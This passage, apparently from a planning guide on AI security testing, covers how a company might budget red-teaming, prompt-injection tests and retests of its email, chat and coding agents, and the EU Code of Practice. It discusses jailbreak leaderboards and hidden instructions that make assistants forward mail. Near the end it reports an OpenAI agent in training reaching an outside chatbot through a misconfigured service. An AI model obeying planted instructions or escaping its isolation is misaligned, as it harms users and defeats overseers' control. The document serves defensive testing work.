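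Those were capability tests. Such a rule is harder to use in attack testing, because the range narrows quickly when nothing succeeds, even though more attempts might still produce a rare success. The software therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately. A five-point range is also too wide to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate, and the rule saves fewer repeats when a test has fewer to begin with. The items must also come in random order, or the software may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

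### Ordering attacks under a fixed budget

If the company cannot afford to run its whole library, it can try the most promising attacks first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested this with a fixed library of 30 attacks on three models and, for GPT-5.2, three added defences. Each harmful request got at most five attempts, and testing of that request stopped at the first success. The table compares three ways of ordering the attacks on GPT-5.2 without added defences.

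| Order based on | Requests broken within five attempts | Attempts per request | Attack tokens per request | Tokens to choose the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 2.60 | 3,535 | none |
| Past rates, updated with new results | 77.6% | 2.53 | 2,426 | none |
| The same, plus a language model's ranking | 79.8% | 2.40 | 2,446 | 11,885 |

Ordering attacks by their past success rates provided most of the benefit. Trying them in random order broke only 19% of the requests within five attempts. Updating the rates with new results cut attack tokens by a further 31% at no extra charge. With one defence, the language model's ranking and the updates together cut attempts per request from 3.39 to 2.71.

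The savings have limits. On GPT-5.2 without added defences, the language model used about 11 times as many tokens choosing the order of attacks as that order saved. About 90% of its input was cached, but even if cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, the ranking would cost about twice what it saved. On the two easier models, updating the rates slightly increased the number of attempts. Rankings also go out of date when safeguards change. With one filter added, the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and attacks tried in the old order succeeded on only 19% of requests.

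Because the method stops at the first success, it can miss other weaknesses. It also favours attacks that are likely to work, so the company cannot use the results to estimate an average success rate. The company needs a separate random sample of attacks from the library to estimate that rate.

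## Choosing which configurations get a full test

A full test of one email configuration costs about $2,500, four times as much as a reduced test. The hypothetical company has 26 configurations, and many of them don't justify the higher price. It can rank them by risk, select the riskiest, and then add enough others that every pair of settings appears together in at least one full test.

### Ranking configurations by risk

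An attacker can do harm only if they can get text to the model and the model has the power to act on it. The company can score each configuration on possible harm, exposure to attackers' text and the model's power to act, then multiply the three scores.

| Score | Possible harm | Exposure to untrusted input | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | only the system's owner can add text | none |
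| 1 | embarrassment or wasted time | only staff can add text | shows answers to its user |
| 2 | loss of some confidential data | outsiders can add text, but a filter checks some of it | acts after a person approves |
| 3 | loss of many people's private data, or control of other systems | anyone can add text, with little checking | acts on its own |

Multiplying the scores works better than adding them because a configuration that neither outsiders nor staff can reach gets a zero, however powerful it is. If the company added the scores, a configuration with 3, 0 and 3 would tie with one with 2, 2 and 2. The multiplied scores only rank configurations, so 18 doesn't mean three times the risk of 6.

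| Configurations | Harm | Exposure | Power | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, standard safeguards | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Email assistant, strict safeguards | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Coding agent (always strict) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Support chat, standard safeguards | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Support chat, strict safeguards | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Document search | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The strict setting gets a lower exposure score because its filter scans files from outside. The lower score is provisional because attackers can adapt to a filter, as they did with SnapGuard. If attacks get past the filter in a full test, the exposure score should go back to 3.

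The company also has to consider how much each configuration differs from those already fully tested. A different model, scaffold, set of tools or safeguard setting is a large difference, because attacks often fail to carry over between models and environments. A different reasoning setting is a small difference, because changing it affected success rates only slightly in earlier experiments.

| Risk score | Large difference from every fully tested configuration | Small difference from one of them |
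|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | full test | reduced test |
| 4 to 19 | reduced test | reduced test |
| 1 to 3 | reduced test | no test |
| 0 | no test | no test |

Under these rules, the company would run three full tests, one for each model in the email assistant with standard safeguards. It would never do a fresh search against its coding agent, which can run commands on its own. The cut-offs are also judgement calls, so the company needs a second method that doesn't depend on them.

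### Covering every pair of settings

Pairwise coverage means choosing configurations so that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test. Software testers have used it for decades because one or two settings cause most failures in ordinary programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found this pattern in research from 1999 to 2004, described in its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, and also found that progressively fewer failures needed three or more settings. In a NASA database system described in NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, 67% of failures needed only one setting to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three.

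The same guide gives the example of an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. That makes 72 possible platforms, but ten tests cover every pair.

The company's original 48 configurations contain 44 pairs of settings, such as the large model with the email assistant or strict safeguards with low reasoning. Twelve tests cover every pair. Each cell in the table is one test and shows its safeguard and reasoning settings.

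| Model | Email assistant | Support chat | Coding agent | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | standard, high | strict, low | strict, high | standard, low |
| Medium | strict, low | standard, high | standard, low | strict, high |
| Small | standard, low | strict, high | strict, low | standard, high |

The rows of the table show that every model is tested once in each environment and once with each of the four combinations of safeguards and reasoning. The columns show that every environment is tested with both safeguard settings and both reasoning settings. No smaller table could work, because there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of model and environment, and each test includes only one pair.

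Trying every model in every environment would have revealed exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's unusual weakness in computer use.

The savings grow with the number of settings. NIST's guide covers every pair of setting values on an Android phone with 29 tests, out of 172,800 possible configurations. Machine-learning researchers use the method too. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of software that includes machine learning, covers every pair of values for ten on-off settings with 12 of 1,024 configurations.

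### Rebuilding the table for the configurations that exist

Four of the 12 tests are of no use to the company. The small model has no high reasoning setting, which rules out its tests in the support chat and the document search. The coding agent won't start under standard safeguards, and the company has retired the large model from the support chat.

The company can't just delete these four tests. NIST warns that deleting an impossible test also removes the possible pairs in it. Without the medium model's coding test, for example, nobody would test the medium model in the coding agent. Testers should list the impossible combinations and build a new table that avoids them. NIST's free program ACTS can build the table automatically. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several other programs that build such tables, including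 PICT.

Eleven tests are enough for the 26 remaining configurations, one for each remaining pair of model and environment. The document search needs no safeguard setting because both settings behave the same there.

| Model | Email assistant | Support chat | Coding agent | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | standard, high | retired | strict, low | high |
| Medium | strict, low | standard, high | strict, high | low |
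| Small | standard, low | strict, low | strict, low | low |

### Weaknesses that need three settings

Suppose the medium model tends to follow instructions hidden in attached files, only the email assistant can send data to a stranger, and only the standard safeguards let such files through unscanned. An attack can then succeed only in a configuration that combines all three.

The 11 tests would miss this weakness because none of them combines the medium model, the email assistant and standard safeguards. Every pair of these settings is tested and passes, but the company's mail is still at risk. The test of the medium model in the email assistant uses strict safeguards, so the filter catches the file. The medium model is tested with standard safeguards in the support chat, which can't send mail. The email assistant is tested with standard safeguards only on the large and small models, which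 ignore the instructions.

The original 48 configurations contain 76 combinations of three settings, but the 12-test table covers only 48 of those combinations. Covering all 76 would take 24 tests, half the full list.

NIST's guide says that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, even in ordinary software, and is insufficient for critical systems. It is unclear how well these figures from conventional programs apply to AI models.

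The closest evidence on AI models concerns harmless changes to their inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) asked four models questions about images. It blurred or otherwise altered the images, made changes such as typing errors to the questions, and tried all 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions. For the two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed with each change applied alone failed under at least one combination. But fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

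Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. Each percentage is the share of vulnerable questions that a method found for the Qwen models.

| Which combinations to try first | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| A set that covers every pair of settings | 53–57% |
| The strongest changes | 65–68% |
| Those that most often caused failures in other models | about 80% |

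The experiment did not involve attacks on the models, and it tested combinations of inputs rather than configurations. Still, the results suggest that a planner who has evidence about where failures occur should not rely on pairwise coverage alone. The company's risk scores are judgements, so they are weaker evidence than the failures measured in the experiment. After each test round, the company should adjust its choices based on the weaknesses it has found.

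The company therefore adds its riskiest production configurations by hand. The three with the highest scores all run the email assistant with standard safeguards, one on each model. Two are already in the table of 11. The third, on the medium model, is the one with the hidden weakness. Adding it at low reasoning brings the number of full tests to 12. The other 14 follow the rules in the previous table of risk scores.

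| Environment | Full test | Reduced test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Support chat | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Document search | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 2 |

The two configurations that get no test are low-risk, and they differ from fully tested document-search configurations only in reasoning. The company should run the email tests first, so that if time or money runs out, it has already tested its riskiest system.

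### Screening before testing in depth

A quick screen of every configuration can show whether the plan has overlooked an obvious weakness. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit research group FAR.AI, used screening to choose among attacks. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that get a model to comply with more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area.

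One team had 1,500 attacks and 360 harmful requests. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team first tried each attack on 40 requests, eight from each of five subject areas, which took 240,000 attempts. An attack advanced in a subject area if it worked on at least four of the eight requests. The team then tried the advancing attacks on 24 new requests in that area, and tried those that passed this second round on all 72.

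With a perfect grader, an attack that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage. But in a check against human judgement, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were random, the attack's chance of failing would rise to about 22%. An attack that works 25% of the time would usually fail the first stage even with perfect grading. This threshold is acceptable in a search for very reliable attacks, but a company that worries about a single leaked mailbox needs a lower one.

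Attacks that take little effort to create can still show where a model is most vulnerable. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500. The expert's attacks worked far more often, but on the two vulnerable models, both sets were most successful in much the same subject areas. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.93.

The invented company can screen its configurations with 30 stored attacks, run once each. Attacks that have beaten robust models are the best choice because they carry over most often. The company can also start with low reasoning, which is cheaper and generally easier to attack. Timm and colleagues similarly used medium reasoning in the first stage for the two models that had resisted attacks in pilot tests, and planned to retest any promising attack at high reasoning.

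Sixteen of the company's 26 configurations use low reasoning, and each of the other ten has a low-reasoning version among those 16. If the support chat and document search cost as much per attempt as the email assistant, calls to the target models for all 16 would cost about $316, nearly all of it for the coding agent. Staff time could cost more, since connecting 16 configurations at two hours each would cost $4,800. If the software can switch models and settings within an environment, testers need only four connections, which would cost $1,200.

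If attempts are independent, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of revealing a weakness that attackers can exploit 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of revealing one they can exploit 1% of the time. A screen that finds nothing is therefore no reason to cancel a planned full test. If a stored attack succeeds on a configuration due for a reduced test or no test, engineers should fix the weakness, and testers should then run a full test on that configuration to look for others.

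### How far a test set can shrink

The company could also save money by running fewer attacks on each configuration. Researchers have made capability tests much shorter, but mostly to find out which model is best.

The largest savings are for static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions without using tools. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) found that, on the HELM text scenarios, a rough test is enough to find a new model's approximate rank, and only models near the top need a more detailed one. Hugging Face puts the resulting saving at 100 to 200 times, with nearly the same ranking.

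Agent benchmarks shrink much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks. Hugging Face describes this as a 2 to 3.5 times reduction, although the percentages give 1.8 to 3.3 times. Agent benchmarks also have fewer tasks to begin with, and each remaining task still requires a long run.

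Short tests preserved the ranking of agents much more reliably than they predicted the agents' actual scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, about 90% of pairs of agents stayed in the right order, even when the short test included an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability.

Security testers usually need an absolute claim, and the tasks that Ndzomga removes correspond to the attacks they most need to keep. An attack that works on all ten email configurations doesn't help rank them, so the filter would drop it, although it is the most urgent to fix. The filter would also drop an attack that works on only one of the ten, even if that configuration handles the most sensitive mail.

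*N-GLARE* (2025) reports a safety test that costs at most 1% as much as conventional red-teaming. It examines a model's internal activity instead of generating and grading answers. But the paper also measures success by whether the test ranks models in the same order as conventional red-teaming does. In addition, most customers of closed models cannot see the internal activity that the test examines.

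Perlitz and colleagues found that reducing the number of questions in each scenario barely affected the rankings, while removing whole scenarios made them unreliable. When cutting security tests, the company should likewise remove near-identical attacks before it removes any scenario. It should also keep every attack that has ever been the only one to break a configuration.

### Using results that others have paid for

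Model providers publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. A provider can run far more tests than most customers, so its results are a useful starting point, but it also chooses which tests to run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its own comparison, points out that laboratories usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with its predecessor. A customer may therefore learn that a model has improved but not whether it is better than a competitor's.

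FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It ran the same attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
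| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These are large differences between models that a company might otherwise consider interchangeable. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, report a similar spread in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). In September 2026 the company sent six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The worst model gave harmful help 44% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

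FAR.AI's results are minimum estimates of vulnerability. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, even though these attacks can be especially effective against robust models. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. So a model may have a universal jailbreak even if none is known.

The more important limit for the invented company is that FAR.AI attacked the models through direct chat requests, with no agent scaffold. The attacker in these tests is a user who wants help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the email assistant's user is the victim of a stranger who sends a message. A model can be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still forward private mail when a hidden instruction tells it to. For misuse testing, Oathout and colleagues give the related advice to test the model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use it that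 way.

Kaur explains that a published success rate is hard to transfer because it depends on the model, the attack method, the grading rule, the threat model and how testers chose their samples. Even the ranking of models may change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models under different scaffolds on the same capability tasks. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the rankings scored 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

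The company can divide the work as follows.

| Question | What outside results can show | What the company still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | a good deal, if the version and reasoning setting match | a sample, with its own system prompt and filters |
| Does the model obey hidden instructions? | how the model behaved in simulated agents | the same kinds of attack in its own scaffold |
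| Can an attacker make the assistant leak mail? | very little | its own send tool, permissions and approval steps |
| Can hostile text reach the model? | nothing | its own mailboxes, documents and other data sources |
| Do the company's filters work? | how a similar product performed elsewhere | its own filters, with attacks adapted to them |

The company can also upgrade some of a model's reduced tests to full ones if that model does badly on an outside leaderboard. FAR.AI suggests using leaderboards this way to focus limited testing budgets. A good result should not lead the company to downgrade the email assistant's full tests, because it provides little information about the assistant's tools and data.

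### Sharing results in one format

Outside results are often hard to reuse because each publisher records different details. Every Eval Ever is a common format and public collection for AI test results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of institutions, launched it in February 2026 for developers and independent testers, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

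IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the four parts of a record: who produced the result and how, which model they tested, the settings they used, and what the scores mean. Contributors can also include the model's answer to each prompt. Software converts results from three common testing programs, so contributors don't have to retype them.

For a deployer, the record of settings may be more useful than the score, because it shows how closely the test resembles the deployer's own system. But contributors may leave fields blank, and a record that omits the reasoning setting or the exact model version is much less useful for choosing tests.

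The format also suits single models better than complicated agents. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer asks how to record a system that routes requests among several models, and the reply is that support will come later. The company would therefore need its own notes on tools, permissions and data sources, but it could still use the format to keep its results comparable between rounds.

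Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That estimate is for capability benchmarks. A security team would save less because each deployer has different tools and data, and the team may have good reason not to publish attacks that still work.

### Public tests that go out of date

Developers can see published tests too, which is one objection to relying on them. A developer may train a model to refuse the exact attacks in a public set, or the set may end up in the training data by accident. The model then passes without becoming much safer against new attacks. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new attacks based on the ideas behind public ones.

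Capability tests have similar problems. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks, of which seven had no hidden tasks and five had hidden tasks too similar to the public ones. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed one scaffold after finding that test data had leaked into it.

The usual answer is to keep some tests private or replace them regularly. FAR.AI withholds some attacks and plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change. However, outsiders cannot fully check private tests, and regular replacement makes it harder to compare scores over time.

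*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, published by the security vendor F5, illustrates the second problem. Between two editions in 2026, the security score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B fell from 92.37 to 77.58, and two other Qwen3.5 models also lost more than ten points. The models' publicly released weights don't change under a given version name, so the drops probably reflect a change in the tests or scoring. A company that compared one model's old score with another's new score could easily choose the wrong model.

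The company can avoid this confusion in its own library by keeping one group of attacks fixed and replacing another group each round. It should report the two success rates separately. The fixed group shows whether a configuration has changed, and the new group shows whether it resists attacks its developers have not had a chance to block. Engineers who build the filters should not see the new group until the test is over.

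## Deciding when a new version must be tested again

The company now plans 12 full tests and 12 reduced ones. Their results will apply only to the versions that testers attacked, and some of those versions will change within weeks. Repeating every test after every edit would cost too much, but waiting for the next scheduled round could leave a serious weakness open for months. The company therefore needs a retesting rule for each kind of change.

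### What to do after each kind of change

Replaying stored attacks is usually enough if a change leaves the model, the attackers' routes and the possible harm much as they were. A new search for attacks is needed if the change could create weaknesses that no stored attack targets.

| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | replay and fresh search | a pass on one model says little about another |
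| Provider update | replay everywhere, fresh search on configurations chosen for full tests | old attacks may fail while new ones work |
| Fine-tuning | replay and fresh search | training changes the model itself |
| Compression | replay, plus fresh search on high-risk configurations | small changes throughout the model can alter which attacks work |
| Changed system prompt | replay; fresh search if the edit affects how the model treats outside text or when it may act | most edits are minor, but these affect security directly |
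| New tool or permission | replay and fresh search | no stored attack aims at the new action |
| New data source | fresh search if outsiders can write to it, otherwise replay | it may give attackers a new route |
| Stricter or replaced safeguard | replay and fresh search with adapted attacks | the safeguard may stop only familiar attacks |
| Loosened safeguard | replay, starting with attacks it used to block; fresh search if it was the main protection | old attacks may work again |
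| Newly published attack | adapt it, add it to the library and run it | the system is the same, so only the new attack needs running |

If a replay succeeds where the old version resisted, testers should follow it with a fresh search, whatever the table says.

The company should update the inventory and the risk scores before testing. Suppose the document search starts to accept files from suppliers. Its exposure score rises from 1 to 3 under standard safeguards, which raises its risk score from 2 to 6. The strict setting's file filter, which never ran there before, now scans those files. The two safeguard settings no longer behave the same, so the company has to separate the five rows it merged, and its list grows from 26 configurations to 31.

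The inventory also shows which configurations a change affects. A new version of the medium model affects 12 of the original 26. Under the company's plan, five of those get a full test, six get a reduced test and one gets none. A new tool in the email assistant affects ten configurations, of which four get a full test and six get a reduced one.

### Why replay can make a new version look safer than it is

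Suppose the library holds 60 attacks that all work against a model's old version. The new version resists 30 of them but is vulnerable to 40 others that failed against the old one. Replaying the library would show the success rate falling from 100% to 50%, even though the number of working attacks rose from 60 to 70.

The library in this example can't show that the new version is worse, because every attack in it already worked on the old version. Testers should also keep attacks that failed on the old version, because any that now succeed are evidence of a new weakness. But even a library with both kinds leaves out attacks nobody has thought of yet, and in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best new attack was far more effective than the best existing one.

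### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning is further training on an organisation's own examples, such as past replies to customers. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. A model's refusals and its resistance to hidden instructions depend on the same weights as everything else it does, so either process can disrupt these behaviours by accident.

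The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats further training as a possible reason to reassess a model, along with new tools and more computing power when the model is used. It also lists fine-tuning as a way to attack a model's safeguards. The effect of further training will depend on the model and the training data, so the company should measure it on its own system.

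It can do this by running the same attacks on the same day, twice on the original model and once on the changed one. The second run on the original shows how much results vary by chance. Testers should count the attacks that changed from failure to success or the reverse, since many results can change while the average stays the same. If 10 of 100 attacks work on the original and 10 work on the compressed version, but only four work on both, then 12 results have changed. That would mean little if the two runs on the original also differed on 12 attacks, but if they differed on two, compression has probably changed the model's weaknesses.

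For the email assistant, three runs of 500 attempts would cost about $71 in target calls at the earlier price. If testers then search for new attacks, they should put the same effort into both versions. Otherwise the one they attacked for longer will probably look weaker. They should also rerun the ordinary tasks, since fine-tuning can change how competent the agent is.

A fine-tuned model also adds to future testing. When the provider retires the base model, the company has to fine-tune the replacement and test the result as a new model.

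### Catching updates that nobody announced

Some version names point to whichever model the provider currently serves, so the model can change without any action by the customer. Safeguards can change even when the version name is fixed. The company can watch for both kinds of change by rerunning a small number of attack attempts every week. Fifty attempts on one email configuration cost $2.35, which comes to about $122 a year for weekly runs.

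The alarm needs a threshold higher than one success. If attacks normally succeed 1% of the time, an alarm that goes off at the first success in 50 weekly attempts would go off by chance in 39% of weeks. An alarm at three successes would do so in 1.4% of weeks, or less than once a year. If an update raised the success rate to 10%, this alarm would have an 89% chance of detecting the change in the first week. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance of detection would be 8% each week. These figures assume independent attempts, so the 50 should come from many different scenarios.

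When the alarm goes off, testers should run the replay again before starting a larger test. They should also check the model name in recent responses and ask the provider about changes to its filters.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires after a change

Developers of the most advanced models, like their customers, have to decide which versions need a new assessment. The EU's Code sets out one approach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An ordinary deployer like the invented company has no duties under the Code.

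The Code dates from 10 July 2025. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

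Before releasing a model, a signatory assesses its systemic risks and sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The examples of such grounds are:

- a condition that the provider had said would invalidate its explanation has come about;
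- the model's abilities, tendencies, tools or computing resources have changed materially;
- people use the model differently or build it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last of these can apply to a model that hasn't changed, for instance after someone publishes a powerful new attack. If the provider deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate.

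A signatory must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

### When a related model counts as similarly safe

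A provider can claim this status by comparing the new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and have a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The provider must also know enough about the reference's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models. A provider can use another developer's model as the reference only if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including its weights.

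Under Appendix 2.2, the new model then has to meet three criteria:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to expect an increase.

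The provider must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. Any signatory can use the exemption, whatever its size.

| Duty | What happens for a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent external evaluators | not required for the risk in question |
| Updated report every six months | not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publishing a description of the risk results and safeguards | not required |
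| Identifying risks and running the benchmarks | still required |
| Sending the AI Office a Model Report | still required, with a justification of the status |

External evaluation is the most expensive of the duties that no longer apply. Appendix 3.5 requires it in addition to the provider's own tests, and the evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the provider. The only other exception is for a provider that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. That provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Who counts as qualified is still under discussion, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the question.

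The exemption can also lapse. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps after a serious incident, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped.

### Releasing three models together

Suppose a provider wants to release a large, a medium and a small model on the same day, all advanced enough for the chapter to apply. The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. External evaluators would have 12 combinations of model and risk to test.

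The large model is the most capable, so it goes through the full process with outside evaluators for all four risks. The medium model scores lower on every benchmark and has the same safeguards. If the provider foresees no new kind of harm, the medium model qualifies for all four. The small model scores lower still, but the provider has removed its filter for cyberattack requests to make it faster. Removing the filter could increase the risk, so the small model needs outside evaluation for cyberattacks but qualifies for the other three risks.

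That leaves five combinations instead of 12. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If one team tested the combinations one after another, the exemption would reduce the work from 240 business days to 100.

The large model can't serve as a reference until the AI Office has received its report. If the AI Office agrees, a provider can send a short interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. On a plain reading, a provider that does this for the large model couldn't yet use it as the reference on launch day, but could compare the smaller models with an earlier model.

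One report can cover all three models if nobody could understand the assessment of one without the others. That's probably the case if the provider trained the smaller models on the large one's answers and gave them a shared set of filters, but probably not if a separate team built the small model with its own data and safeguards. Combining the reports saves paperwork, but it doesn't exempt any model from testing.

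The Code also distinguishes separate models from versions of one model. Versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the report has to describe how those differences affect the risks. But a comparison with a reference model is between one version of each model, so a provider can't show that an unfiltered version is safe by comparing the filtered version with the reference.

### Similar scores, different resistance to attack

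The exemption's weak point is its benchmark criterion, under which a lower score counts as a sign of lower risk. That is reasonable when the harm depends on what the model knows. If a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, an attacker gains little by getting past its refusals. But the score is a less reliable sign of risk for an email assistant, because a hijacked assistant can forward someone's mail without any rare knowledge.

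In the Gray Swan competition, a model's ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attacks. Among Anthropic's models, attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5. Under the Code, a small model's low benchmark scores would count in its favour even if it were easier to attack.

The third criterion should catch such a difference, but only if the provider knows about it, and a provider that hasn't attacked the small model may not. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to test safeguards under attack in their own evaluations. The more a provider relies on those safeguards to accept the risk, the more thorough the tests must be.

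The benchmarks may also be weak for some risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. If a provider can't yet measure a risk well, similar scores are poor evidence that two models pose equal risk.

The reply to these objections is that qualified evaluators are scarce, and testing weaker models leaves them less time for the most dangerous one. In the example, the exemption frees 140 business days for more work on the large model. Some of that work would also help with the smaller models, since attacks that beat a robust model often work on weaker ones.

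This is a good argument for testing the smaller models less, but not for leaving them untested, because replaying attacks takes so little effort. A provider could replay every attack that worked on the large model against the other two, then add a short fresh search on each. If this showed that either was easier to attack, the provider would have to consider the difference under the third criterion.

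Outsiders also have trouble checking a claim of similarity. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and report formats.

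A deployer should also be careful with such claims because the Code focuses on large-scale harms. A provider could correctly call a new model similarly safe even if it leaked more private mail than the old one, so the invented company would still need to test the new model in the email assistant.

### Reviewing one model at several stages

A model may also need another review when it moves to a new setting, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

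| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | an isolated environment | isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out |
| Staff use | outside isolation, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | training, filters and monitoring | before this stage: tests for evading restrictions, and replays of past coding work |
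| Release | with the public and customers | training, filters and later investigation | before this stage: wider evaluations and automated attacks, plus outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI calls the move from research to staff use a major change in risk. Once staff use a model, it could reach the company's own code and messages if it misbehaves, so a single review before public release would come too late. In the last review, OpenAI also re-examines the alerts that its monitoring raised while staff used the model, which is evidence the earlier reviews lacked.

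The invented company could apply the same idea to a new agent. It might test the agent before a pilot with ten staff, again before opening it to the whole company, and again before opening it to customers. Each of these steps changes who can get text into the model's input or how much harm the model can do. If another step changes neither, a replay should be enough.

Reviews between stages don't catch everything, because an agent can find a flaw in the stage it is already in. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured internet-address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

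### What scheduled retests catch

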